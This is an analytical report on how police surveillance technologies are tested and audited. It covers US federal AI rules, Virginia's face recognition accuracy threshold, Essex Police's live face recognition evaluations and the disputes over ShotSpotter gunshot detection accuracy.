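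1. test it before deployment in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use;
2. write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
3. get an independent review and have an official formally accept the remaining risk;
4. monitor it in use, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight;
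5. offer people affected by its decisions a way to appeal, where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public.

An agency that can't see the code or the model may test the system by submitting queries, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second method is weaker because a vendor that runs the test could use a specially tuned version of the system. The independent reviewer can be a colleague in the same agency, as long as that person did not work on the system. Such a review should catch honest mistakes, but a junior official may find it hard to block a project that the head of the agency wants.

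Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

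M-25-22 addresses the risk that a buyer who leaves access out of the contract may never get it. Since autumn 2025, agencies putting a contract out to tender have had to tell bidders if they expect a high-impact use, and to include terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the product. This is probably the more useful of the two memoranda for an auditor, because vendors are most willing to grant access before they have won the contract.

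The memoranda set no error limit, so each agency decides what result is good enough. They are also less explicit about bias than the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, which required agencies to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. A British force that had never checked its software for racial bias would clearly breach *Bridges*, while a federal agency that had never checked could argue that it had considered civil rights in its impact assessment.

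These rules do not cover most American policing because the country's roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies answer to state legislatures and city councils.

### Virginia's 98% rule

Virginia is unusual in setting a numerical accuracy threshold for face recognition in law. Since 2022, the state's purchasing division has had to approve face recognition products before local police can use them. NIST must have tested the algorithm, with a true positive rate of at least 98% on one or more datasets relevant to the intended use. The algorithm must also show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors must supply new NIST results every year.

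The advantages of this are that vendors can't choose a friendly laboratory, small police departments don't need to pay for a test, and anyone can look up the results. Washington State, by contrast, requires vendors to let outsiders test their products but doesn't guarantee that anybody will.

The difficulty is that 98% means little without a threshold. NPL's results for Cognitec show why, although Virginia would use NIST's figures instead:

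| How the laboratory counts a true positive | True positives | Passes at 98%? | Searches for people not in the database that return someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person scores above 0.90 | 91.9% | No | 0% |
| Right person scores above 0.85 | 97.4% | No | 0.2% |
| Right person scores above 0.80 | 99.0% | Yes | 2.7% |
| Right person scores above 0.70 | 99.8% | Yes | 32.6% |
| Right person comes first, at any score | 99.9% | Yes | 100% |

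The software passes only when its match threshold is lowered, which produces more false matches. A rule that counts only true positives therefore gives the vendor an incentive to set a low threshold. NIST publishes results both at a fixed false positive rate and for the top-ranked candidate regardless of score, and Virginia's law doesn't specify which the purchasing division should use.

The word "minimal" is similarly vague. At a threshold of 0.70, Cognitec's system missed hardly anyone, so its true positive rates for Black and White subjects must have been almost identical, even though its false match rates for the two groups differed fourfold. A vendor could report only the true positive rates and call the variation minimal. The phrase "one or more datasets" also lets a vendor rely on its best relevant result. A stronger rule would specify the dataset, a fixed false positive rate and a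 numerical limit on the gap between groups.

In Virginia, police can't use a facial recognition match to establish probable cause for a warrant, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. The law also bars police from tracking people in public in real time. These limits probably do as much to prevent wrongful arrests as the 98% accuracy rule, because they apply even when the software works as well as it did in the laboratory.

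### City ordinances

More than twenty American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, many of them based on a model that the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting in 2016. In Oakland, California, a city department that wants new surveillance technology must write an impact report and a policy for its use. A commission of residents reviews both documents, and the city council votes on whether the department may use the technology. If the council approves, the department must report every year on how it used the technology and what it cost. New York City's law is weaker because the council does not vote on whether the police may use a technology. The police must publish a policy for each one, and an inspector general checks whether they follow it.

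These ordinances make documents public that journalists or researchers could otherwise spend months requesting. They also let elected politicians reject a technology even if it works perfectly, which no laboratory can do. But councils mostly rely on what the police and the vendor write about accuracy. A council may have no better evidence than a sales brochure, and few councillors would know to ask about the threshold.

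Local rules can also be loosened within a few years. San Francisco adopted one of the strictest ordinances in 2019, including a ban on face recognition by city departments. In March 2024 its voters allowed the police to try other new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval for a policy.

### What a SAFETY Act designation attests

Vendors of weapons scanners and other security products sometimes advertise a designation under the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Evolv has done so for its scanner. Because the Department of Homeland Security issues the designation, a school or stadium could easily mistake it for a government test result.

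The US SAFETY Act is meant to limit lawsuits against companies that sell anti-terrorism products. Congress worried that companies would not sell these products if one attack could bankrupt them. If terrorists strike a place that uses a designated product, the law caps the vendor's liability at an amount of insurance set by the Department of Homeland Security. A higher level, called certification, gives the vendor an additional legal defence and a place on a list of approved products.

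The department's reviewers consider evidence that the product is useful and effective. For certification, they also ask whether it performs as intended, meets the vendor's specifications and is safe. The vendor assembles the application, and the reviewers generally assess existing evidence instead of running a new laboratory test. They also ask questions unrelated to accuracy, such as whether the vendor would withhold the product if it had no legal protection.

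A designation therefore shows that the department found the vendor's evidence good enough for this legal protection. It does not give a detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms, and the application is confidential. The designation also concerns terrorism. A scanner might detect rifles well but knives poorly, and finding knives usually matters more to a school. The liability cap would not normally apply if a pupil smuggled in a knife and stabbed a classmate in a quarrel.

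### Who tests, against what limit, and who sees the result

| Rules | Who must test | Pass mark | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British police, current law | The force must take reasonable steps to check for bias | None in law; guidance suggests at most 1 false alert per 1,000 people | The force decides, subject to freedom of information law |
| British police, planned law | An "independent" tester | Not yet set | Not yet clear |
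| US federal agencies | The agency, sometimes through the vendor | The agency chooses | Mainly the agency; the public gets a list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |
| Virginia police | NIST | 98% true positives and "minimal" variation between groups | Anyone |
| US city ordinances | Usually nobody | A vote or a published policy | Anyone, but few results to see |
| SAFETY Act | The vendor supplies evidence | The department's judgement | The vendor and the department |

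Britain has a stronger legal duty to look for bias than Virginia, but Virginia has a clearer pass mark and more open results. A British code could combine these strengths fairly easily by requiring an outside laboratory to publish error rates for each group at the threshold police will use, and by setting a maximum for each rate.

A lower maximum would require a larger test. If the code applied the College's maximum of 1 in 1,000 to each ethnic group separately, a laboratory would need to test at least 3,000 people from each group, with no false alerts among them, to be 95% confident under the Rule of 3 that the true rate was below the maximum. NPL recruited 401 people in total. A maximum of 1 in 100 would require 300 people from each group, which a laboratory could probably recruit for a national test. To enforce the stricter maximum, the government would almost certainly have to let laboratories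 use official photographs of people who had never volunteered, as NIST does with visa and border pictures.

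## Several assessments of one product: live face recognition in Essex

Essex Police had no national standard to test against, so it gathered its evidence piecemeal. The force has used live face recognition regularly since August 2024, with software made by the Israeli company Corsight and supplied by Digital Barriers. Two of the outside checks measured how many wanted people the software finds, and their results were very different.

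| Check | Who asked for it | What the assessors worked with | Error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government tests, 2022 | Corsight, by its own account | The algorithm | Yes, though one set is in doubt |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, March 2025 | Presumably Corsight | The company's management of AI | No |
| BSI algorithm audit, 2025 | Presumably Corsight | Algorithms, models and datasets | The force cites none |
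| Cambridge experiment, February 2025 | Essex Police | The working system in the street | Yes |
| NPL test, 2025 | National police bodies | The algorithm, run on stored video | Yes |
| ICO audit, November 2025 | The ICO | The force's handling of personal data | No |

### What the vendor supplied

British public bodies write equality impact assessments to show that they have considered discrimination. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) sets out the evidence Essex Police relied on. Jennings also authorises the deployments, so the assessment is the buyer's own account.

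When the force was choosing a product in 2024, Corsight gave it figures attributed to a NIST test of July 2022. They show how often an algorithm called Corsight_003 wrongly judged two photographs to be of the same person: 0.05% of the time for White women, 0.07% for Black men, 0.10% for White men and 0.11% for Black women. The assessment describes the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.06 percentage points, as the smallest of any algorithm tested. The highest rate is 2.2 times the lowest.

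Even if the figures are right, they come from a match threshold too loose to use in the street. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a watchlist of 2,000 people would produce a false alert for about 86% of passers-by (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The force has to use a much stricter threshold, where the gaps between groups may be quite different.

The figures may not be right. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support them or the claim that Corsight had the least biased algorithm. NIST publishes its results, so the force could have looked for the figures there. Critics raised the problem in May 2025, but the February 2026 version of the impact assessment still contains the figures and the claim.

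Corsight also cited a September 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which the company's algorithm identified 99.8% of people overall and over 99.3% in every skin tone group. This is better evidence because the department publishes the results. But it lists the algorithms under aliases, so a buyer depends on the vendor to say which entry is its own (Corsight's was "Tioga").

In an earlier version of the impact assessment, the force said it would set the software "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives equitable. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of another company's product, NEC's NeoFace. A score of 0.6 from NeoFace can't be compared with a score of 0.6 from Corsight. The force has actually used 0.55, which it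 usually writes as 55, at every deployment.

The force chose a threshold of 55 after its own two-day trial in July 2024, which used police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. There were no false alerts at 45, and the force added ten points for safety. That was sensible, but under the Rule of 3 it would have taken about 3,000 passes without a false alert to show that the system met even the College of Policing's ceiling for false alerts.

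### A certificate and a 3D-printing standard

Ashby and colleagues write that "the Corsight software achieved the ISO 42001 accreditation" in March 2025, but software can't hold that certificate. They also say the algorithm "passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1, which has no pass mark.

The BSI audit is harder to assess. The impact assessment describes it as an independent check of algorithms, models and datasets, and lists four standards. Three are at least relevant, since they deal with bias in AI, the robustness of neural networks and the performance of machine learning. The fourth is about medical image-based modelling for 3D printing, specifically segmentation, which means separating the parts of a scan, such as bone from soft tissue. It has no obvious bearing on live face recognition.

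There may be an innocent explanation. The entry reads like a description of everything BSI's auditing service offers, which would have medical customers too. If so, the force copied a list of available tests without finding out which ones BSI had applied to Corsight. The entry gives no sample size, threshold or error rate, so it is almost no evidence for the software, however good BSI's work was.

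### Why one test found 51% and the other 89%

The force did better when it commissioned its own experiment. In February 2025 Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist.

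NPL tested Corsight's Apollo 4 software for the National Biometric Function and the office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser, using the pictures and street video from its NeoFace test.

| At threshold 55 | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Cameras | Essex Police's own | Those used in the 2022 deployments |
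| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Passes | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| TPIR | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black minus White TPIR | About 10 percentage points, significant | 3 percentage points, not significant |

Chance can't explain a gap of nearly 39 points in the overall rate. Even if each Cambridge actor counts as only one independent result, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The watchlist probably doesn't explain the gap either, since NPL's list of 180,000 images should have made its test slightly harder, if anything.

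A software update is a possible explanation but doesn't fit the dates very well. Corsight did adjust its algorithm in response to the Cambridge findings. But the impact assessment dates NPL's testing to May 2025, and the force seems to have received the Cambridge report in about August, so an improvement prompted by that report would have come too late to affect NPL's tests.

The setting and the cameras are more likely causes. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) filmed on bright, sunny days, asked participants not to look down at their phones, and used reference photographs taken the same day. Two cameras covered the area, so one could catch a face that the other missed. In Chelmsford in February, the light would have been weaker and people probably wore more hats and scarves. Essex Police later fitted new wide lenses and raised the minimum face size the system would process, which suggests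 that its pictures had not been ideal. However, NPL's lowest daily TPIR was 84%, so ordinary variation between its sites is far too small to explain the gap.

The force has some evidence of its own about how often the system misses people on the watchlist. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, staff replayed the footage at a threshold of 40. The live system had produced five alerts, four of them correct. The replay produced four more, and staff thought the faces looked like people on the watchlist, though they couldn't be certain. If staff were right, the live system had found only four of at least eight wanted people, which is much closer to Cambridge's result than to NPL's. But at NPL's false alert rate for a threshold of 40, a crowd that size would produce about eight false alerts, so the extra four may have been lookalikes.

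The two TPIRs therefore probably measure different things. NPL's is a fair estimate of what the algorithm can do with good pictures, and Cambridge's is the better guide to how the force's equipment performed in Essex that winter. Running Apollo 4 on recordings from the Essex vans would show how much of the gap between them comes from the pictures.

### Did the studies disagree about ethnicity?

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's summary of the research, says both studies found that the software was best at identifying Black men. The studies differed on whether the result was statistically significant.

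Part of the reason is that NPL, as in its Idemia test, compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once, which gave a p-value of 0.15. The two groups furthest apart were Black men, at 94.3%, and White men, at 86.5%. Comparing them directly using NPL's standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.002. But this pair was picked after seeing the results, as the most extreme of 15 possible pairs, so the significance threshold should be stricter. A Bonferroni correction lowers it to 0.0033, and the difference is still significant, though only narrowly.

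That doesn't prove the algorithm favours one group, because NPL's participants were unevenly spread across its filming days. More Black participants came on 28 July, when the system did best for everyone, and NPL says this contributed to the differences. An analysis that adjusted for the filming day would be more informative than either p-value.

The lower hit rate in Chelmsford may also have widened the gap. Suppose the two groups' match scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one centred slightly higher than the other. That small shift changes more results when the threshold cuts through the middle of the curves than when nearly everybody scores above it. The shift needed to produce NPL's 3-point gap at a TPIR of 89% would produce a gap of about 7 points at 51%, which isn't far from Cambridge's 10.

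### Four false positives out of six

The Cambridge researchers recorded six false positives, four of which involved Black participants. Black people made up 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%), and the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the imbalance, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. They called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

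If each false positive is independent and equally likely to involve any observation, the chance of at least four out of six involving Black participants is:

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 0.03

A result this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But false positives tend to cluster on particular people. NPL recorded seven false positives at threshold 55, all from three participants, and its averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. If Cambridge's six came from three people, two of them Black, the probability of such a result by chance rises to about 14%, so "suggestive" is about the right word for it.

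The threshold that produced the six also matters, but neither Briefly nor Wilding and Booth give it. It was probably well below 55. Ashby and colleagues report that the Cambridge researchers found no disparity in false identifications at 55 and thought the force could lower the threshold and still avoid false positives. NPL's rates also suggest a threshold well below 55. With a watchlist of 2,000, about the force's average, 2,251 passes would be expected to produce 0.04 false alerts at a threshold of 55, and fewer than one even at 40.

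If so, the six false positives are weak evidence about the force's actual use of the software, but they are relevant to any plan to lower the threshold. NPL also found significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below, where Black women had the highest false alert rate. Essex Police's statement that neither study found disproportionate false identification is therefore reasonable for a threshold of 55 but too broad as a description of the algorithm.

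### Can it be unfair to find more of the right people?

The main Cambridge finding was that the system correctly identified Black people on the watchlist more often than White people. If 100 people from each group walked past, it would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people.

Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black, and he objects to this. Two people wanted for the same offence would face different risks of arrest because of how the software handles their faces. Most people would object if officers checked every Black driver's licence but only half of White drivers' licences, even if every fine was deserved. The disparity could also grow over time, since more arrests mean more custody photographs and possibly more entries on later watchlists. In searches for missing people, White people would be at a disadvantage,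 because a White child at risk would be less likely to be found.

The opposing view is that nobody has a right to evade arrest. NPL gives more weight to false alerts than to misses because a false alert can send an officer to stop an innocent person. Essex Police also regards false identification as the central national concern. On this view, the software's fault is that it misses too many White suspects, and the remedy is to find more of them rather than degrade the software until it misses everyone equally.

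Both sides could agree on that remedy, but the obvious way to pursue it is to lower the threshold, which is fairer to people on the watchlist but less fair to people who aren't. In NPL's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap between Black and White men from about 8 points to 5. With the full list of 180,000, it also raised Black women's false alert rate from 0.83% to 5.02%, while White women still had no false alerts. Better cameras might help people on the watchlist without harming everyone else.

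### The pause

The force stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. It has given two reasons, and the impact assessment contains both. One is the Cambridge report. The other is a run of three false alerts in nine days, after only one in the previous year:

- On 18 August the system accepted a watchlist image of just 1.9 kilobytes, which it should have rejected.
- On 23 August a reasonable picture produced a score of 55.19, barely over the threshold. The man or woman stopped did look very like the person on the list.
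- On 26 August a large side-on photograph of a missing child produced a false match with a score of 75.46.

On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all of its false alerts. That explanation fits the first case and the Southend one, where staff had uploaded a thumbnail, but it doesn't really fit the second. The third is the most worrying, because NPL saw no false alert above 61. Raising the threshold by a few points would not have prevented it.

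Corsight changed the system to reject watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide and to wait until a passer-by's face reached 60 pixels, up from 50. Both changes should reduce false alerts, but the second could also make the system miss more people on the watchlist. Neither Cambridge nor NPL tested the new settings on the force's cameras.

The ICO's auditors arrived in November. Biometric Update reports that they gave the force's live face recognition a "reasonable" level of assurance on data protection and its retrospective searches a "high" one. These grades are not a verdict on the software, because the ICO does not assess the technology in detail, as it explained after auditing two Welsh forces (ICO, 2025). The auditors could not have watched a normal deployment, because there were none during the pause. The audit brought the pause to public attention in March 2026, through the ICO's *Why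 data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the ICO told the force to reduce the risks before starting again.

### Choosing between two studies

Also in November, the force took the conflicting results to an independent committee that advises Essex public services on data ethics. The committee told it not to ignore either study, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). It suggested bringing the Cambridge and NPL researchers together to work out why their results differed, and testing the algorithm regularly in local conditions.

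The force says it used both reports, but its published account does not describe such a meeting. The force asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. Taylor is well qualified, but his office had helped commission NPL's test, so he was not a neutral judge of the two reports.

Taylor advised against setting the threshold above 55, or below 50 without exceptional need. The force could move to 51, but he thought that finding 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms. Neither figure fits Essex well. The 0.23% must come from NPL's results with 180,000 images. With 2,000 images, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, or slightly under one per deployment. The 1.7% comes from video on which the software already found 89% of people. If it was finding only half of them in Chelmsford, a lower threshold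 might have gained considerably more than 1.7%.

NPL's own criteria also permit lower settings than Taylor did. For a watchlist of 1,800, NPL considers the software equitable at 50 and even at 45, because Black women's false alert rate stays below 1 in 1,000. A setting of 55 is still defensible, since it protects passers-by and the force had years of use ahead to reconsider it. But the force chose it using figures that understated the likely benefit of a lower setting and overstated its drawbacks.

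### Back on the streets

Deployments resumed in April 2026 at the same threshold. The force's revised procedure adds quarterly reviews of the stops that follow alerts. By late July the force had scanned more than 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, leading to 173 alerts, 143 stops or other interventions and 57 arrests, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). ID Tech Wire attributes these results to an NPL evaluation, but they are the force's operational figures. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* traces the claim of no false positives to a company announcement.

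The record on false alerts is encouraging. Before the pause, the force counted four in about 2.6 million faces, while NPL's rate would have predicted nearly 50. NPL's estimate rests on only three people, so it could easily be too high for Essex. The force's way of counting may also help explain the gap. The force counts an alert as false if the operator rejects the match or officers find that they have the wrong person, but 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, so nobody checked those people's identities. The force's website also lists one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts, so officers may stop someone by mistake even when the software has a clean record.

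None of this shows whether the system still misses half the people it is meant to find. Big Brother Watch also notes that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, which makes the number of misses a practical concern.

The quarterly reviews can't settle whether the system is biased by ethnicity either. Essex Police says its past alerts, stops and arrests show no disparity, but it doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. If 20% of alerts are for Black people, that could mean equal treatment or a large bias, depending on what share of the wanted people who walked past were Black. Repeating the Chelmsford experiment with the revised software and the new lenses would measure both how often the system misses people on the watchlist and the gap between ethnic groups.

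## Audits of gunshot detectors, weapons scanners and crime prediction

The Cambridge researchers in Chelmsford could count the faces the software missed because they had hired the actors and knew who was on the watchlist. Auditors of gunshot detectors, weapons scanners and crime prediction software rarely know the right answers. Officers who reach the scene of a reported shot and find an empty street can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and drove off or set off a firework. A guard can search the person who triggers a weapons scanner, but nobody searches the thousands who walk through without triggering it. If software predicts a burglary on a block and none follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or a patrol car may have scared the burglar away.

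### Testing without the right answers

Controlled tests measure fairly well how often a system misses a gunshot or a weapon. Police can fire guns at known places and count the shots the sensors catch, and a tester can carry a dummy weapon through a scanner. But these tests don't show how many alarms will be false in ordinary use, which depends on things like how many fireworks go off in the neighbourhood or how many people bring a laptop to the stadium.

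Local conditions can also affect performance more than differences between products do. In 2022 ShotSpotter met its contractual target everywhere in New York except Manhattan, where it missed the target in eight months of the year. The company told the New York City Comptroller's auditors that noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem had kept its sensors from detecting some shots.

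No body runs a common test for these products as NIST does for face recognition, so evidence about one brand is a poor guide to another. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that Phoenix's council voted in December 2026 to keep using FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter. Most published research on gunshot detectors concerns ShotSpotter. For FireFLY, the police had an internal evaluation that showed faster responses and a limited 2021 university study that called for a more rigorous one.

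Auditors of gunshot detectors mostly compare alerts with later police records. Officers find evidence of a shooting after some alerts and an innocent cause after others. After most, they find evidence of neither, and much of the argument about accuracy is over how to count these alerts.

### The 97% claim

ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, has advertised 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It paid the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics to check these figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts sent to customers from 2019 to 2021 and gives 97.69% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.36%.

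Edgeworth used ShotSpotter's data on the number of alerts, the possible errors that police customers had reported, and the company's decision on each report. An alert therefore counted as correct unless a customer reported an error and ShotSpotter agreed. On that basis, about 2,400 alerts were false.

The consultants tested whether a few customers who rarely reported errors were distorting the average. When they removed the tenth of customers who reported errors least often, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the distortion was small. But the test can't show that the typical customer reports most errors. An officer who finds nothing usually doesn't know whether there is an error to report. In New York in June 2023, police classed 5% of alerts as unfounded, about 14 times Edgeworth's false positive rate.

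Edgeworth also mistakenly writes that the system isn't meant to detect weapons of less than 25 mm, which would exclude any ordinary handgun or rifle. It presumably meant .25 calibre, a quarter of an inch, which is the limit in New York's contract.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that the 97% figure lacks scientific rigour and that ShotSpotter has not allowed a reasonable level of independent review. *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking's reply to a group that campaigns against police violence, rejects the charge that Edgeworth's work is unreliable. Edgeworth established that SoundThinking had added up its own records correctly, but could not determine from the data it had how many of the 672,496 alerts were gunfire.

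### What the Chicago and New York auditors counted

The Chicago Office of Inspector General, which investigates the city's own departments, had access to records that Edgeworth did not use. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), examined the outcome codes that officers reported for every alert that the city's emergency dispatchers sent to police between January 2020 and May 2021.

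Of 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, 4,556 (9.1%) ended in a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. Leaving out the 8,346 alerts with no outcome code raises the figure to 10.9%. The Inspector General's summary mentions the smaller total, 41,830, but gives the percentage for all 50,176. The higher figure may be fairer, because dispatchers had marked 8,379 ShotSpotter records as duplicates, which is so close to the number without an outcome code that many are probably the same records.

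The codes didn't distinguish gun homicides from others, so the analysts also counted every homicide as a gun crime, which favoured ShotSpotter. Their result and the 97% figure measure different things, so no reasonable adjustment would bring the result near 97%.

| Figure | What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's review, 2019–2021 | No error that a customer reported and the vendor accepted | Incidents in the vendor's records | 97.7% |
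| New York contract, first half of 2023 | Any alert | Alerts plus confirmed shootings without one | Over 90% |
| New York auditors, June 2023 | Police confirmed a shooting | 940 alerts | 13% |
| Chicago, all alerts | Report of a likely gun crime | 50,176 alerts | 9.1% |
| Chicago, known outcomes | Report of a likely gun crime | 41,830 alerts | 10.9% |

In the vendor's review, an alert counts as correct unless someone shows otherwise, while in the auditors' three figures it counts only if officers find evidence. Under New York's contract, every alert counts in ShotSpotter's favor, even if police find it false, but a missed shooting counts against it only if police confirm it. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter issued 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 confirmed shootings, for a score of 78%. If police could confirm a fifth of those alerts, as they did citywide that July, ShotSpotter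 caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

New York's contract with SoundThinking has no penalty for false alerts, which gives the company a significant incentive to over-report, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. SoundThinking calls it "absolutely false" that it has no contractual liability for false alerts, and it may have such liability under other contracts.

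The New York auditors checked eight months in all. Between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings. The auditors chose some of the months deliberately, including the one with the lowest contractual score, and warn that the results can't be projected to other periods.

Chicago's analysts could also read officers' reports of street stops, which an accuracy rate would not cover. They matched 1,056 alerts to stops involving 1,740 people, and police recovered guns after 152 of those alerts. Other stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter without referring to a particular alert. In a sample of 72 of these, many officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area. Any false alerts may still have made officers more suspicious of people nearby.

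### Does finding nothing mean that nobody fired?

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), another review for the vendor, argues that dispatch data cannot show whether an alert was gunfire. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, had analyzed Chicago's dispatch records and found that about 86% of alerts led to no crime report. Edgeworth's objection is sound, and it applies equally to the Inspector General's percentages. The most common outcome code in Chicago, used for 70.5% of alerts with a recorded outcome, was "other police service", which does not indicate whether anyone fired a gun. By the same reasoning, the absence of a complaint does not show that an alert was correct.

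In a letter to New York's Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that police can fail to find evidence of real gunfire. Revolvers don't eject their cartridge cases, people fire from cars, pick up the cases or run away, and witnesses may be too frightened to talk. The company attached recordings from alerts that police had never confirmed and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots.

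The letter is less fair to the auditors. It accuses them of inventing their own definition of a confirmed shooting, but they used the police department's categories, and the letter later criticises "the standard that NYPD uses". The auditors also kept the 771 unconfirmed alerts separate from the 47 unfounded ones. A critical brief from the University of Michigan (2026) is less careful, citing Chicago's alerts without a crime report to support a claim about "false positives", a term that should be kept for alerts not caused by gunfire.

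Based on the New York records for June 2023, between 13% and 95% of alerts were real gunfire. The lower figure assumes that none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and the upper figure assumes that all of them were. The range can't be narrowed using the police data. As the Manhattan Institute notes, few alerts are demonstrably incorrect, but many are unproductive.

An auditor could narrow it by asking independent experts to classify recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks. The experts would not be told which were which, and their answers on the known recordings would show how often they were wrong. A handful of recordings chosen by the vendor proves only that some unconfirmed alerts were real, which the auditors had not denied.

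SoundThinking also argues that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported to the emergency number, 911, so the lack of a call doesn't show that an alert was false. Edgeworth cites a figure of 88%, from a Brookings Institution study in Washington, DC. That study used ShotSpotter data, so using it to defend the alerts is partly circular. If people called 911 about 120 of 1,000 alerts and every alert was gunfire, 88% of shootings went unreported. If half the alerts were false and nobody called about those, the figure is 76%. A large share of gunfire may well go unreported, but nobody can work out how much from ShotSpotter's alerts without checking them independently.

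An auditor can measure how much officer time alerts take without settling the argument. New York officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 on each unfounded one, a total of about 427 hours in June 2023 if one officer attended each. A city might reasonably decide that faster help to victims justifies that time, but it needs the figure to make that decision.

### Comparing sensors with callers

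Without ground truth, auditors can compare ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, since the same police force investigates both. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) did this using several years of records. Officers classed 25% of alerts and 24% of calls as unfounded, and wrote a report after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. This suggests that the low yield is partly a result of investigating reports of gunfire in general, whether they come from sensors or callers.

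The headline result is more favorable to ShotSpotter. The auditors counted 63% of alerts as "productive", compared with 61% of emergency calls about gunfire, but they included those that officers had closed with "no report needed". Officers might well use that code when they find nothing, and it accounts for 45% of the outcomes in each group. Without it, fewer than a fifth of the alerts or the calls would count as productive. Emergency calls about gunfire had also roughly halved since ShotSpotter expanded, so the remaining calls may not be typical of earlier ones.

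The difference was larger in Durham, North Carolina. Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* covers a 12-month trial with 1,447 reports of gunfire, 282 of which police confirmed. ShotSpotter alone produced 57% of the reports but only 26% of the confirmed shootings. That works out to a confirmation rate of about 9% (73 of 825 reports), compared with about 34% when somebody had called 911, with or without an alert. Some of the alerts without a call were presumably false, but a single shot in an empty car park is also less likely to leave a witness or much evidence.

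Police in Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, kept a "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook" of what they found after each alert. They had no comparable record for incidents reported only by phone, so the evaluation by Duke's Wilson Center (2025) couldn't make the same comparison. According to CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville*, 1.8% of incidents with only a ShotSpotter alert led to an arrest. That rate can't be judged good or bad without the arrest rate for incidents reported only by phone.

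Cleveland's council received a broader study in 2025. According to Government Technology's *Report Finds ShotSpotter Results Mixed for Cleveland Police*, two university researchers analysed 87,000 alerts, watched officers respond and surveyed hundreds of people. They judged ShotSpotter reliable at identifying when and where someone had fired, but found that it rarely helped investigations and did not deter crime. Only 10% of alerts led to an officer's report, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland to replace ShotSpotter with Flock Safety*.

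The New York auditors found that officers arrived 98 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call. The police replied that this left out the time people take to call, which neither side could measure. The Cleveland researchers found that calls typically came four minutes after the alert, so the New York figure probably understates the advantage in cases where someone calls. Cleveland police credited ShotSpotter with helping to save 53 lives. Somebody had also called 911 in all but one of those cases, and the researchers had no medical records to show whether the minutes saved had mattered.

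In St. Louis, a 2026 evaluation by Southern Illinois University Edwardsville found that gunshot alerts led to the recovery of large numbers of shell casings, which is good evidence that many of the alerts were for real gunfire. Gun arrests did not rise in proportion, so an accurate detector can still be of limited use to detectives.

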